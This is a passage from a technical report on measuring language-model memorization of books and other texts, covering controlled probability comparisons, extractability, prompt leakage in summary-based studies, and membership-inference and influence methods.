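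The researchers set the limit for each older book at the highest probability of any passage in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten. They then calculated how much of the older book lay inside at least one continuation with a probability above that limit.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Limit | Share judged memorized | Share with a limit 100,000 times higher |
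|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

Before setting the limits, the researchers had to remove quotations of older text from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had certainly seen many times, and it also quotes *The Hunger Games*. One well-known line could have pushed the limit close to 1 and hidden nearly all the memorization in the older book. The researchers used Claude to search the web for the origins of the highest-scoring passages, and a person confirmed each one before removing it.

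The researchers did not remove the quotations in the older books. Some of the 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* may therefore be text that Llama learned elsewhere, such as the biblical verses and the Obama speech that Phi 4 had also memorized. Phi 4 exceeded its much stricter limit in only four small areas of the book, so quotations probably account for little of the 31.3%.

*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data like the other three. Yet its probabilities were almost indistinguishable from those of Finder's later novel, and only one passage exceeded the limit. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the model trained on *Killer Instinct*, another book that was in the training data but not measurably memorized. The result also shows that the comparison does more than detect whether a book is older than the model.

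The limits for books have no known false-positive rate, because each limit is the highest score in a single later book and neighboring passages overlap, so they are not independent. The limits also differ by a factor of a million between pairs, which suggests that another control book could have given a noticeably different result. The choice of control book probably matters little for the three books with clear signs of memorization, since raising the limits 100,000-fold lowered the share judged memorized by only 3 to 13 percentage points.

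### Memorized, but too improbable to appear

A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence that a model has memorized it, because it corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, which is high for prose that the model has not seen. A few unlikely tokens can also make the total very small. If a model gives 44 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the other six a probability of 0.001 each, the product is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. That is hundreds of times the limit for *The Da Vinci Code*, but no user would ever see the model produce the passage exactly.

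How many attempts a passage needs follows from its generation probability P. The chance of failing once is 1 − P, and the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − P)ⁿ. To see the passage at least once with a probability of c, a user needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − P)

attempts. For c = 95%, this is roughly 3 / P when P is small. A passage with a probability of 16.2% takes 17 attempts, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed results matched the predicted ones.

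For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. They therefore propose to call a text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of attempts would produce it. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, compared with the 68.5% they judge memorized. Allowing up to five changed tokens in 50 raises the 12.3% to 18.7%.

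Small changes matter because a model often spreads its probability over several versions of a memorized passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model produced the exact text with a probability of 14.3%, and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. If all three count as recall, the model would recall the passage in more than a third of attempts.

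How the user gets text out of the model also affects what counts as realistic. The same study uses beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step instead of only one. This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. When Cooper and colleagues applied it to *The Da Vinci Code*, it recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including some passages that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. Beam search needs access to the model's probabilities, so it works on models people can download but not through an ordinary chat window.

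The difference between memorized and extractable text could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if people can get the work out without much difficulty. On that view, much of what Llama has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* might not count as a copy, even though it is in the weights.

### When there is no good comparison

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would have been without memorization, the limit will be too low and the real false-positive rate will be higher than stated. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch can remain no matter how carefully researchers choose the controls.

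Older and newer texts differ in how well the training data covers their subjects. A Wikipedia entry from 2024 may mention an election result or a new company that is absent from the training data, while an entry from 2022 mentions people and events that many other pages in that data describe. The older entry could score higher even if the model had never been trained on it. Fiction has the same problem, because reviews and fan sites repeat the names and plot of a famous novel but not those of its new sequel. Using a later book from the same series helps a little, since the books share some characters.

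The Phi 4 control avoids this difficulty by keeping the text the same, but the two models differ in much more than whether they trained on the book. Phi 4 has 14 billion weights and trained mostly on synthetic text, so it might predict a novel less well than Llama 3.1 70B even if neither had seen it. Because the two kinds of control have different weaknesses, a claim supported by both is stronger than one supported by either alone.

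For some authors, no close match can exist. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, and his Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data. Researchers can compare them with recent detective stories by other people, or with new English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the researchers describe the controls and qualify the claim. Victorian phrases might be more or less predictable than modern ones, so researchers would be wise to require a large margin.

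A chatbot generates text by picking probable words, so its own output will tend to score higher than a passage that a person wrote, whether or not the model memorized it. Comparing that output with newspaper articles from after the cutoff would therefore be unfair. The test works for a text that exists independently of the chatbot, such as an article that the output seems to match. If nobody can find an original, a high probability may reflect only the way the model generated the text.

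### What a user can do without the probabilities

The methods in this section work best when an investigator can score any text they choose, which usually means downloading the model. A person using ChatGPT or Claude in a browser sees only the words the system selected. They can still estimate a passage's probability by repeating the same prompt and counting how often the passage appears, but this takes many attempts. If the probability is 1%, they need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage even once. To estimate a probability of 0.1% reliably, they need about 100,000 attempts, according to Cooper and colleagues.

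A simpler approach is to change the score, since the formula for p works with any measure that is applied to every text in the same way. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has memorized a newspaper article could give it the article's opening sentence 20 times, in separate conversations with web search turned off, and record the longest run of words that matches the rest of the article. They would then do the same with 19 articles that the same section of the newspaper published after the chatbot's training cutoff.

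If the suspected article produces a longer match than all 19 controls, p is 1/20, or 5%. That is the lowest p possible with 19 controls, and it is the same whether the article's match is longer by one word or by a hundred, so the size of the gap is also worth reporting. When no control exceeds nine words, a match of 60 is much stronger evidence than a match of ten. With a single control, like the one new novel that Ahmed and colleagues used in their study of commercial chatbots, p cannot fall below one half.

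This simple version will miss most memorized text, because it detects only passages that the model reproduces within a few attempts. A clear difference between the old article and the new ones is informative, but if all 20 articles produce only short matches, the user learns very little.

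## When the prompt supplies the text

Comparing old and new passages works because both groups get the same kind of prompt. Most people who think they have caught a chatbot remembering a document have only one conversation and nothing to compare it with, and the document, or clues to its wording, may have been in that conversation before the chatbot answered. Language models are good at continuing their context, and training gives them internal circuits that specialize in copying, so a chatbot can produce a real document almost perfectly without having memorized any of it.

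Copying is easy to notice when the user has pasted in the whole text, but much harder when the prompt contained only a plot summary or when the chatbot is building on something it made up earlier in the conversation.

### "Repeat after me"

A chatbot that repeats a paragraph the user has just pasted in isn't showing that it remembers the paragraph from training. Cooper and colleagues measured this kind of repetition to show the results an invalid test of memory can produce. They used OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the instruction-following version of Ai2's model. Each prompt contained the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and an instruction to repeat them word for word. The researchers used 3,000 entries from the training data and 3,000 from after the training cutoff. They counted an answer only if every character was right.

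The model succeeded with 70.1% of the texts it had trained on and 70.6% of those it hadn't. With samples of this size, each figure could easily be off by more than a percentage point, so the two rates are effectively equal. A researcher who tested only the training texts would have found about 2,100 exact reproductions and could have mistaken them for evidence of recall.

In about 30% of cases, the model did not copy 50 tokens exactly even though they were in its context. Small errors in a chatbot's version of a document are therefore no sign that it was working from memory rather than from a copy.

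Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had noticed the problem when they studied GPT-2 and made a rule excluding such prompts. Cooper and colleagues point out that a test with matched controls doesn't need this rule. If copying from the prompt raises the scores of unseen texts as much as those of suspected ones, no suspected text stands out, and the test doesn't support a claim of recall. The same applies to any other help the prompt gives, if it helps both groups equally.

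### Most of the document in the prompt

A user may also paste in a large part of a document and ask the chatbot for the rest. Although the missing part is not in the prompt, the chatbot can predict some of it without having memorized it, because documents are repetitive. An encyclopedia article uses the name of its subject throughout, and a contract uses the same defined terms from clause to clause. The more of the document the prompt contains, the more of the rest the chatbot can predict.

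Sonkar and Baraniuk (2024), in *Many-Shot Regurgitation (MSR) Prompting*, deliberately used prompts of this kind. They divided Wikipedia articles and textbooks into segments and gave a model all but the last, formatted as a conversation in which the model appeared to have written some of them. They then counted the runs of words that the model's final segment shared with the real one. For Wikipedia, they compared about 600 articles from long before the models' training cutoffs with about 600 recent ones.

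GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B all produced matching runs for both groups. The older articles had more, and the difference was clearest for runs of ten words or longer. Matches alone would have been misleading because the models also produced them for articles they had probably never seen, so the evidence of memorization is the difference between the groups.

It is unclear how strong that evidence is. Sonkar and Baraniuk report Cliff's delta, a measure of how completely two sets of numbers separate, where 0 means no difference and 1 or −1 means no overlap. It was −1.0 for GPT-3.5, −0.83 for GPT-4 and −0.58 for Llama 3. But they compared total counts of matches at each length, not results for individual articles, so a few articles could have produced most of the difference. The counts also aren't independent, because every ten-word match contains two nine-word matches. Nor did they subtract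 phrases that the final segment shared with the prompt. Such phrases raise the counts for both groups, though perhaps not equally.

A long context isn't always a problem, because what matters is how much of the true text came from outside the model. In the book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a chatbot could end up with most of a novel in its context, but the researchers had supplied only the opening sentence or two and the chatbot had produced the rest.

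### Short prompts that a program has chosen

Even a short prompt can give away the answer if someone has selected it for its effect. Avi Schwarzschild and others proposed a test in 2024 in which a program searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The prompt can be any sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The sentence counts as memorized if

tokens in the sentence ÷ tokens in the prompt > 1

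The idea is that a prompt shorter than the sentence cannot contain all of it, so the rest must come from the model.

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to Llama 2 13B, a model that Meta released in 2023. They first tested a line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token sentence, a ratio of 1.21. They then tested a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about thinking through the worst case and then doing something about it. The search found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. The test therefore counts the remark as memorized, even though Brunson made it after Meta had trained Llama 2.

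The prompt for Brunson's remark is mostly nonsense, but it includes "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", which also appear in the remark. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it shares with the sentence, though they haven't tested the idea. If each shared token counted as one extra token of prompt, two would be enough to lower Brunson's ratio to 23 ÷ 24, or 0.96, and his remark would no longer pass. Gretzky's ratio would stay the same, because his prompt shares none of the quotation's distinctive words.

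Removing shared words would not completely fix the test. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits. With a good language model, it takes only a few bits to identify each token of ordinary English. A 22-token prompt found by search can therefore hold more than enough information to specify a 23-token sentence, in a form that no reader would recognize.

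The researchers also defined "success" loosely in this experiment. In 16 preliminary runs with the original program, 11 of the prompts it marked as successful did not make the model reproduce the sentence when the researchers ran the model normally. They therefore counted a prompt as successful if the sentence's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.9. With an average of exactly 0.9, the Gretzky line would appear in about 17% of attempts and the Brunson remark in about 9%.

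Passing the test is not evidence of memorization, because a sentence from 2026, written after Llama 2 was trained, passes too. Llama 2 had probably still memorized the Gretzky line, because it is so widely quoted.

### Text that the user didn't type

A chatbot's context usually contains more than the user can see on screen. A search tool may have fetched the document, or the user may have attached a file earlier in the conversation and forgotten it. A workplace chatbot may be connected to the company's shared folders. ChatGPT and several other chatbots can also carry details from earlier conversations into new ones, so a fact that seems to come from training may be something the user mentioned weeks ago.

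The context also contains the developer's hidden instructions. If a chatbot prints text from those instructions, it is copying from the context, and the text need not have been in its training data. A chatbot can also invent instructions it never received, and real and invented instructions can look the same to a user.

Links to sources show that a chatbot has searched the web, but an answer without links may still draw on a page it fetched. The chatbot's own account of whether it searched isn't proof, because it generates that answer the same way as any other. People who send prompts through a developer interface can record everything they send and choose which tools the model can use, but they still can't see what the company adds to the prompt.

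### Continuing an earlier invention

The chatbot's own answers become part of its context too. Suppose a user asks for a company's internal policy on deleting accounts, and the chatbot makes one up, including a version number and the name of the team responsible. The team's name may have had a probability of only 2% when the chatbot first generated it. Once the name is in the context, the chatbot will repeat it almost every time the user asks about the policy. It can also write further sections with matching numbers and cross-references.

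A chatbot that had invented the whole policy would be just as consistent, because it continues from its own text, so this consistency doesn't show that a real document lies behind the answers. If Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT for more details of his supposed trial, it could have supplied a date and a court that fitted the 21-year sentence.

Pasting the invented policy into a new conversation and asking for the next section recreates the problem. A better check is to ask the original question again in a new conversation, without the details from the first answer. If the two answers give different version numbers for what should be the same document, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the context cannot be the reason, but they may still agree because the answer is predictable. A name that the model is very likely to generate will come up in many separate conversations, whether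 or not it is real.

### Rebuilding books from plot summaries

A summary contains much of a document's content but little of its wording. How much of that wording a model can rebuild from a summary is central to a dispute over the fine-tuning study by Xinyue Liu and colleagues. They first published the study in March 2026 and have since revised it.

The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. They had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, naming the characters and keeping the original order of the sentences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original excerpts, and tested them with summaries of other books. For 30 of the 81 test books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami.

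Their main measure, book coverage, is the share of a book's words that appear in matches of at least five words, combined over 100 outputs per excerpt. Before counting, the program removes any part of a match that shares five or more consecutive words with the prompt. In an example from *The Handmaid's Tale*, it removes "a return to traditional values" because the whole phrase is in the summary.

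By this measure, the fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Xinyue Liu and colleagues gave the same figure in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Cooper published his objections in September 2026. He argues that many five-word matches don't add up to strong evidence. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output shared more than 20 consecutive words with the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce. He also objects that there was no test on books published after the models' training cutoffs, and that the summaries give away part of the text.

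His example of a leak uses an imaginary book containing the sentence "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". A summary of the book mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to "go down to the marsh". A model that turns this summary into a story could easily write the book's sentence, an eight-word match. The longest run of words that sentence shares with the summary is "down to the marsh", which is four words, so the program removes nothing. Cooper adds that the released code for GPT-4o instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail.

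A real case appears in one of the outputs that Xinyue Liu and colleagues print. Their summary of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* mentions "a balding white man". In both the novel and GPT-4o's output, the next word is "said". Once the program removes the punctuation, five words in a row match, but only four of them are in the summary. Under the stated rules, all five count as memorized.

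### Where the coverage comes from

The version of the paper from November 2026 contains several figures that bear on these objections and were missing from the version Cooper criticized. It doesn't cite his note, so they may not be a reply to it. Some of them concern the length of the matches. The researchers assigned each covered word to the longest match that includes it:

| Length of match | Share of coverage, trained on Murakami | Share of coverage, trained on the same author |
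|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| **Average coverage of a book** | **48.54%** | **35.24%** |

Xinyue Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches. For the average book, however, the table supports Cooper, because between three quarters and nine tenths of the coverage consists of matches of fewer than ten words. The usual minimum of 50 tokens is about 37 words, so only the last row and part of the one above it would meet it. Matches of 50 words or more cover roughly 2.7% of an average book in the Murakami experiment (5.6% of 48.54%) and 0.6% in the other experiment.

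The evidence is much stronger for a few books than for the average one. GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 91.9%, and matches of 50 words or more alone covered 68.9% of the book. Matches of that length covered 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* with Gemini. A coverage score of 85% can therefore mean that a model has largely memorized a book, but the score alone doesn't distinguish such a book from one with many short matches.

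Even complete coverage would not mean that a model had printed the book. The matches are scattered over tens of thousands of outputs, surrounded by other text and often out of order. Cooper points out that a user would need the original book to write the summaries, find the matches and put them in order.

### What each control can detect

The revised paper also gives two estimates of how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers compared each of the 30 books from the same-author experiment with three unrelated books and found an average coverage of 0.90%. When they instead compared each book with the outputs that the fine-tuned models had generated for unrelated books, the average was 11.10%.

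The 0.90% figure is too low to serve as a baseline because it comes from comparing one book with only one other. In the main experiment, each book is compared with about 100 times its own length of generated text, which gives far more chances for a match. The 11.10% figure reflects this. It is almost a third of the 35.24% average coverage in the same-author experiment, so the effect of coincidence is considerable, but it can't explain that average, let alone 48.54%.

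Neither estimate measures leakage from the summaries. A summary of *Pachinko* doesn't mention the dinner party in *Americanah*, so it can't leak "a balding white man" into the comparison. To detect leakage, researchers have to give the model a summary of the same book they score. The table shows which comparisons meet that condition.

| Text compared with the book | Average coverage | Prompt summarizes this book | Fine-tuned model |
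|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated book | 0.90% | no | no model |
| Outputs for an unrelated book | 11.10% | no | yes |
| Outputs of ordinary GPT-4o | 7.36% | yes | no |
| Outputs after training on the same author | 35.24% | yes | yes |
| Outputs after training on Murakami | 48.54% | yes | yes |
| Outputs for a book from after the cutoff | not measured | yes | yes |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning reached only 7.36% when given the right summaries, with no match longer than 26 words. This score may understate leakage from the summaries, because GPT-4o tends to write in an ornate style. Given the summary of *Coraline*'s opening, it produced a house "that wears its history like a cloak", where Gaiman says that the house was very old. Fine-tuning trains the model to write like a novelist, so the model may also get better at turning a summary into a novelist's exact words. The fine-tuned models matched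 unrelated books more closely (11.10%) than ordinary GPT-4o matched the right ones (7.36%). The two averages cover different books and models, but they suggest that fine-tuning by itself increases the number of short matches.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring leakage. The researchers fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories instead of real literature, tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*, and described the result as near-zero extraction. Cooper notes that GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% before fine-tuning to 19.4% after, although its longest match in a single output stayed at 18 words. He argues that if 19.4% is close to zero in a control, the same percentage in the main experiment can't mean that the model has memorized a fifth of a book. Much of the 19.4% is probably due to chance and leakage, but nobody can say how much, because GPT-4o had very likely already trained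 on the novel.

The November version also examines whether the models reproduced more text when the summary revealed more of the excerpt. On average, a summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt and 20% of all the excerpt's meaningful words, names included. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers correlated four measures of this overlap with the length of the longest match. All four correlations were close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.08.

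This is good evidence that the longest matches don't depend on what the summary supplies, but it is little evidence about coverage, because the researchers used only the longest match for each excerpt and coverage consists mainly of short matches. A correlation also can't reveal an advantage that all the summaries provide about equally.

The agreement between the three models has a similar weakness. Their coverage scores correlate across books at 0.90 or higher, and the models tend to cover the same words within each book. Xinyue Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to shared training data. But all three models also received the same summaries, so they would tend to rebuild the same phrases even if they had never trained on the books.

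The missing comparison, in the last row of the table, is feasible. The study includes work by Dan Brown, whose novel *The Secret of Secrets* came out in September 2025, after all three models were released. If the procedure gave that novel a coverage of 25%, then 30% for one of his older books would be very weak evidence of memorization, while 80% would still be strong evidence.

### Passages too long to rebuild

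The dispute over coverage doesn't affect the longest passages. A model trained only on Murakami reproduced more than 460 consecutive words of another author's book in a single output. Cooper accepts that a model could not assemble even a 200-word passage from a summary.

In one printed example, DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced over 400 words of an essay on self-respect from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. The summary mentions a paper bag, cold showers and Cathy from *Wuthering Heights*. The output also includes Waterloo, Napoleon, the playing fields of Eton and a crash program in cricket, all in Didion's words and order, though the summary mentions none of them.

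GPT-4o's output about the dinner party in *Americanah* begins with a loose retelling of the scene, using the guests from the summary and remarks that are not in the novel. It then reproduces verbatim about 200 words of a speech by the main character. The retelling shows what GPT-4o does with a summary alone, and the speech is very unlikely to have come from anything but memory.

Fine-tuned models also reproduced parts of a book that the prompt didn't summarize. For example, 23 summaries from across Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* led models to reproduce text from the same excerpt. An earlier version of the paper reports that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. A summary can't supply the wording of a scene it doesn't describe, though recurring names and phrases may account for some of the shorter matches.

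The study therefore provides strong evidence that these models memorized long passages from many of the books and most of the text of a few. The average coverage of 35% or 49% is not a reliable estimate of how much of a typical book they memorized.

### Precautions

Someone testing a chatbot for memory of a particular document can prevent most of these errors:

1. Start a new conversation for every attempt, and switch off any feature that carries over personal instructions or details from earlier conversations.
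2. Switch off web search, and disconnect files, shared folders and other tools. If the chatbot doesn't allow this, use a developer interface that does.
3. Use the shortest opening that identifies the document, and keep a record of the exact prompt. A headline or first sentence is better than a page, and a summary made from the document is risky because it contains names and events in the right order. Choose the opening before seeing any answers, since trying hundreds of prompts and keeping the best one is a slow version of the search that "extracted" the Brunson remark.
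4. Before counting matches, remove everything that the prompt supplied. Deleting shared runs of five words is not enough. Mark every name, number and unusual word in the prompt, then look for long matches that contain details from none of them.
5. Run the same prompts on documents that the model can't have seen, and prepare those prompts in the same way. If the test uses summaries, the same program should summarize the unseen documents at the same length. For an internal company policy, where newer examples may be hard to find, the tester can ask a colleague to write several new ones and keep them offline until the test.

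## Evidence from probabilities and from inside the model

An investigator who can run a model directly can examine its output, the probability it assigns to each token of a text they supply, the effect of individual training documents on its weights, and its internal activity while it generates an answer. The evidence beyond the output could in principle show that a model was trained on a text it never reproduces. But this evidence is usually weak for a single text, and several methods that seemed to work turned out to measure something else.

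### A score for membership

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The investigator feeds the text to the model, computes a score from the token probabilities, and classifies the text as a member if the score passes a threshold. The methods are called attacks because they come from privacy research.

The best-known score for language models is Min-K%, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based on a simple idea. Any competent model predicts most words of a sentence fairly well, whether or not it has seen the sentence. An unseen text will probably also contain a few words that surprise the model, and training on the text should make those words less surprising. The score therefore ignores the easy tokens and averages the logarithms of the lowest probabilities:

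Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

The score averages the natural logarithms of the E lowest token probabilities, where E is K% of the text's length in tokens. Shi and colleagues set K to 20. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose the text is a ten-token sentence from a ferry timetable. The model gives eight of the tokens probabilities between 0.4 and 0.9, but gives "ferry" only 0.05 and "Thursday" only 0.02. The score uses only those two, whose logarithms are −3.00 and −3.91, so it is −3.45. If training on the sentence had raised the two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be −1.41.

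As with generation probabilities, a high score may only mean that the text is predictable, and a text full of rare names can get a low score even if the model was trained on it.

Shi and colleagues tested the score on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events, counting 394 from before 2017 as members and 394 from 2023 or later as non-members. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a random member scored higher than a random non-member 72% of the time. On GPT-3, a commercial model, the AUROC was 0.88 for excerpts from 50 books it was believed to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They then used the threshold from that test to examine 100 copyrighted books from Books3, and classified more than half of the excerpts as training data for nearly 90 of the books. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on books from the collection.

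### Old texts against new ones

In both tests, every member was older than every non-member. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by taking the unseen texts from the Pile's own test set, which has the same sources and dates as the training data. They tested five scores on Pythia models, and no type of text except computer code gave an AUROC above 0.6. For Wikipedia articles and the largest model, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.517, which rose to 0.719 when the researchers replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onward.

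The score reflected the articles' age, since newer articles mention people and events that are missing from the training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easily this happens by trying to identify the members without using the language model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of WikiMIA's unseen texts, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members. A program that only looked for the latest date in each text found 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%. Counting words also beat Min-K% on the books in the GPT-3 test, with an AUROC of 0.914.

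Das and colleagues did the same for eight test sets. Narrowing the gap in dates did not fully solve the problem. In one set, which compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from one conference's submission template. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found similar differences in six sets that more than ten papers had relied on.

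The figures for GPT-3 are therefore weak evidence about whether it was trained on Books3. A threshold that separates old books from new ones will flag most old books, including any that GPT-3 was not trained on. Calibrated comparisons of generation probabilities also use newer text as controls, but they count a passage only if it scores above nearly all the controls. An AUROC of 0.72, by contrast, can come from a slight overall difference between two groups.

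*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner way to choose the texts. Developers shuffle training data before they use it, so the texts a model reads just before some point in training are of the same kind as those it reads afterwards. The researchers compared texts that a version of Pythia saved partway through training had already read with texts it had yet to read. None of the six attacks tested did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Word-counting classifiers also failed to tell the two groups apart, which confirmed that the groups did not differ in any obvious way.

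| Test of Min-K% | Difference between the groups, apart from membership | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Wikipedia, average of five models | at least six years | 0.72 |
| Duan and colleagues, newer Wikipedia articles as non-members | over three years | 0.719 |
| Duan and colleagues, Wikipedia articles of the same age | none intended | 0.517 |
| Wang and colleagues, shuffled training data | none | 0.489 to 0.502 |

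Researchers have continued to use the flawed sets. *Gap-K%* (2026) presents a new score and tests it partly on WikiMIA. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, trained a small neural network to read the model's probabilities for many possible next tokens, not just the actual one. This adds information because a token with a probability of 0.5 may have one likely alternative or hundreds of unlikely ones, and Min-K% treats the two cases alike. But one of their tests used the same old and new books as the GPT-3 experiment, so a good result there would not show that the network detects membership.

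A score can also miss near-copies of training text. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the attacks usually classified the text as unseen, often more confidently than text that was actually unseen. An average over a whole passage can also hide which part of it changed. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes a test with a planted secret in which the average changed enough to suggest memorization. About 99% of the change came from the ordinary words before the secret, and the probability of the secret did not change.

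### What a well-equipped investigator can detect

Comparing the model with others that did not train on the text corrects for how predictable the text is. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to make such comparisons in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each text, they compared the model being tested with 128 reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

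Even this attack reached an AUROC of at most 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. That result came from a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model gave 0.553. Ten passes through the data raised the AUROC to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights. For many individual texts, the attack's verdict was close to random and could change with the order of the training data.

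The same experiment shows the difference between membership in the training data and memorization. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were, but none of those was realistically extractable. The easiest to extract had about a one in 100,000 chance of being generated on each attempt, so a user would need roughly 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measured the trace left by real documents. Ai2 has released the exact training order of OLMo 2 1B, so the researchers could repeat its last stage of pretraining, 50 billion tokens long, with some documents of their own swapped in. They sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar type, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. Ai2's original model, trained on the same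 data without the insertions, served as the comparison.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. It then trained once on one document from each pair. This raised the probability of each of that document's tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its twin, and the trained document gained more than its twin in 85.4% of pairs. Without the twin for comparison, Min-K% had an AUROC of 0.527, where 0.5 is chance, and the best method reached 0.566. With the twin, the AUROC was 0.767.

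That is still not enough to show that a particular document was in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the comparison with the twin caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. If a million documents were screened and 2,000 of them had been in the training data, the test would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag 9,980, so more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. A refined version of the score caught 8.8%. The detection rate was 52% for short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

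The share of scientific papers detected rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Evidence also accumulates across documents, and thirteen pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group. A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a model trained on its archive but almost none that it trained on any particular article.

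The publisher would need a close reference model and unseen articles of the same kind. When an earlier public version of the model replaced the twin, the number of pairs rose from 13 to 87. The choice of unseen documents mattered even more. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on so many similar papers. Their gain was nearly twice as large as an inserted paper's gain over its partner. When the researchers compared 13 of these never-inserted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

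The trace largely survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, with 89% of the average effect remaining after Banaei and colleagues put both models through Ai2's full procedure. This is the most relevant result for chatbots, but it comes from a model with a billion weights, whose probabilities anyone can read. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not let outsiders supply a text and read the probability of every token in it.

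### Which training texts changed the answer

Influence functions estimate how the probability of a chatbot's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. They help explain why the chatbot gave that answer, which a membership score does not. Measuring a document's effect exactly requires retraining the model without it, but an influence function estimates the effect from the finished model.

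The calculation starts from gradients. For any text, calculus gives the small change to each weight that would most quickly make the text more probable, and the list of these changes is the text's gradient. If a document's gradient points in the same direction as the answer's, training on the document made the answer more likely. Imagine a model with only three weights, where the answer's gradient is (2, −1, 0). One document has the gradient (3, −2, 1), and another has (−1, 2, 4). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 8 for the first document and −4 for the second, so the first made the answer more probable and the second made it less so. The full formula adds a correction, H⁻¹:

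influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

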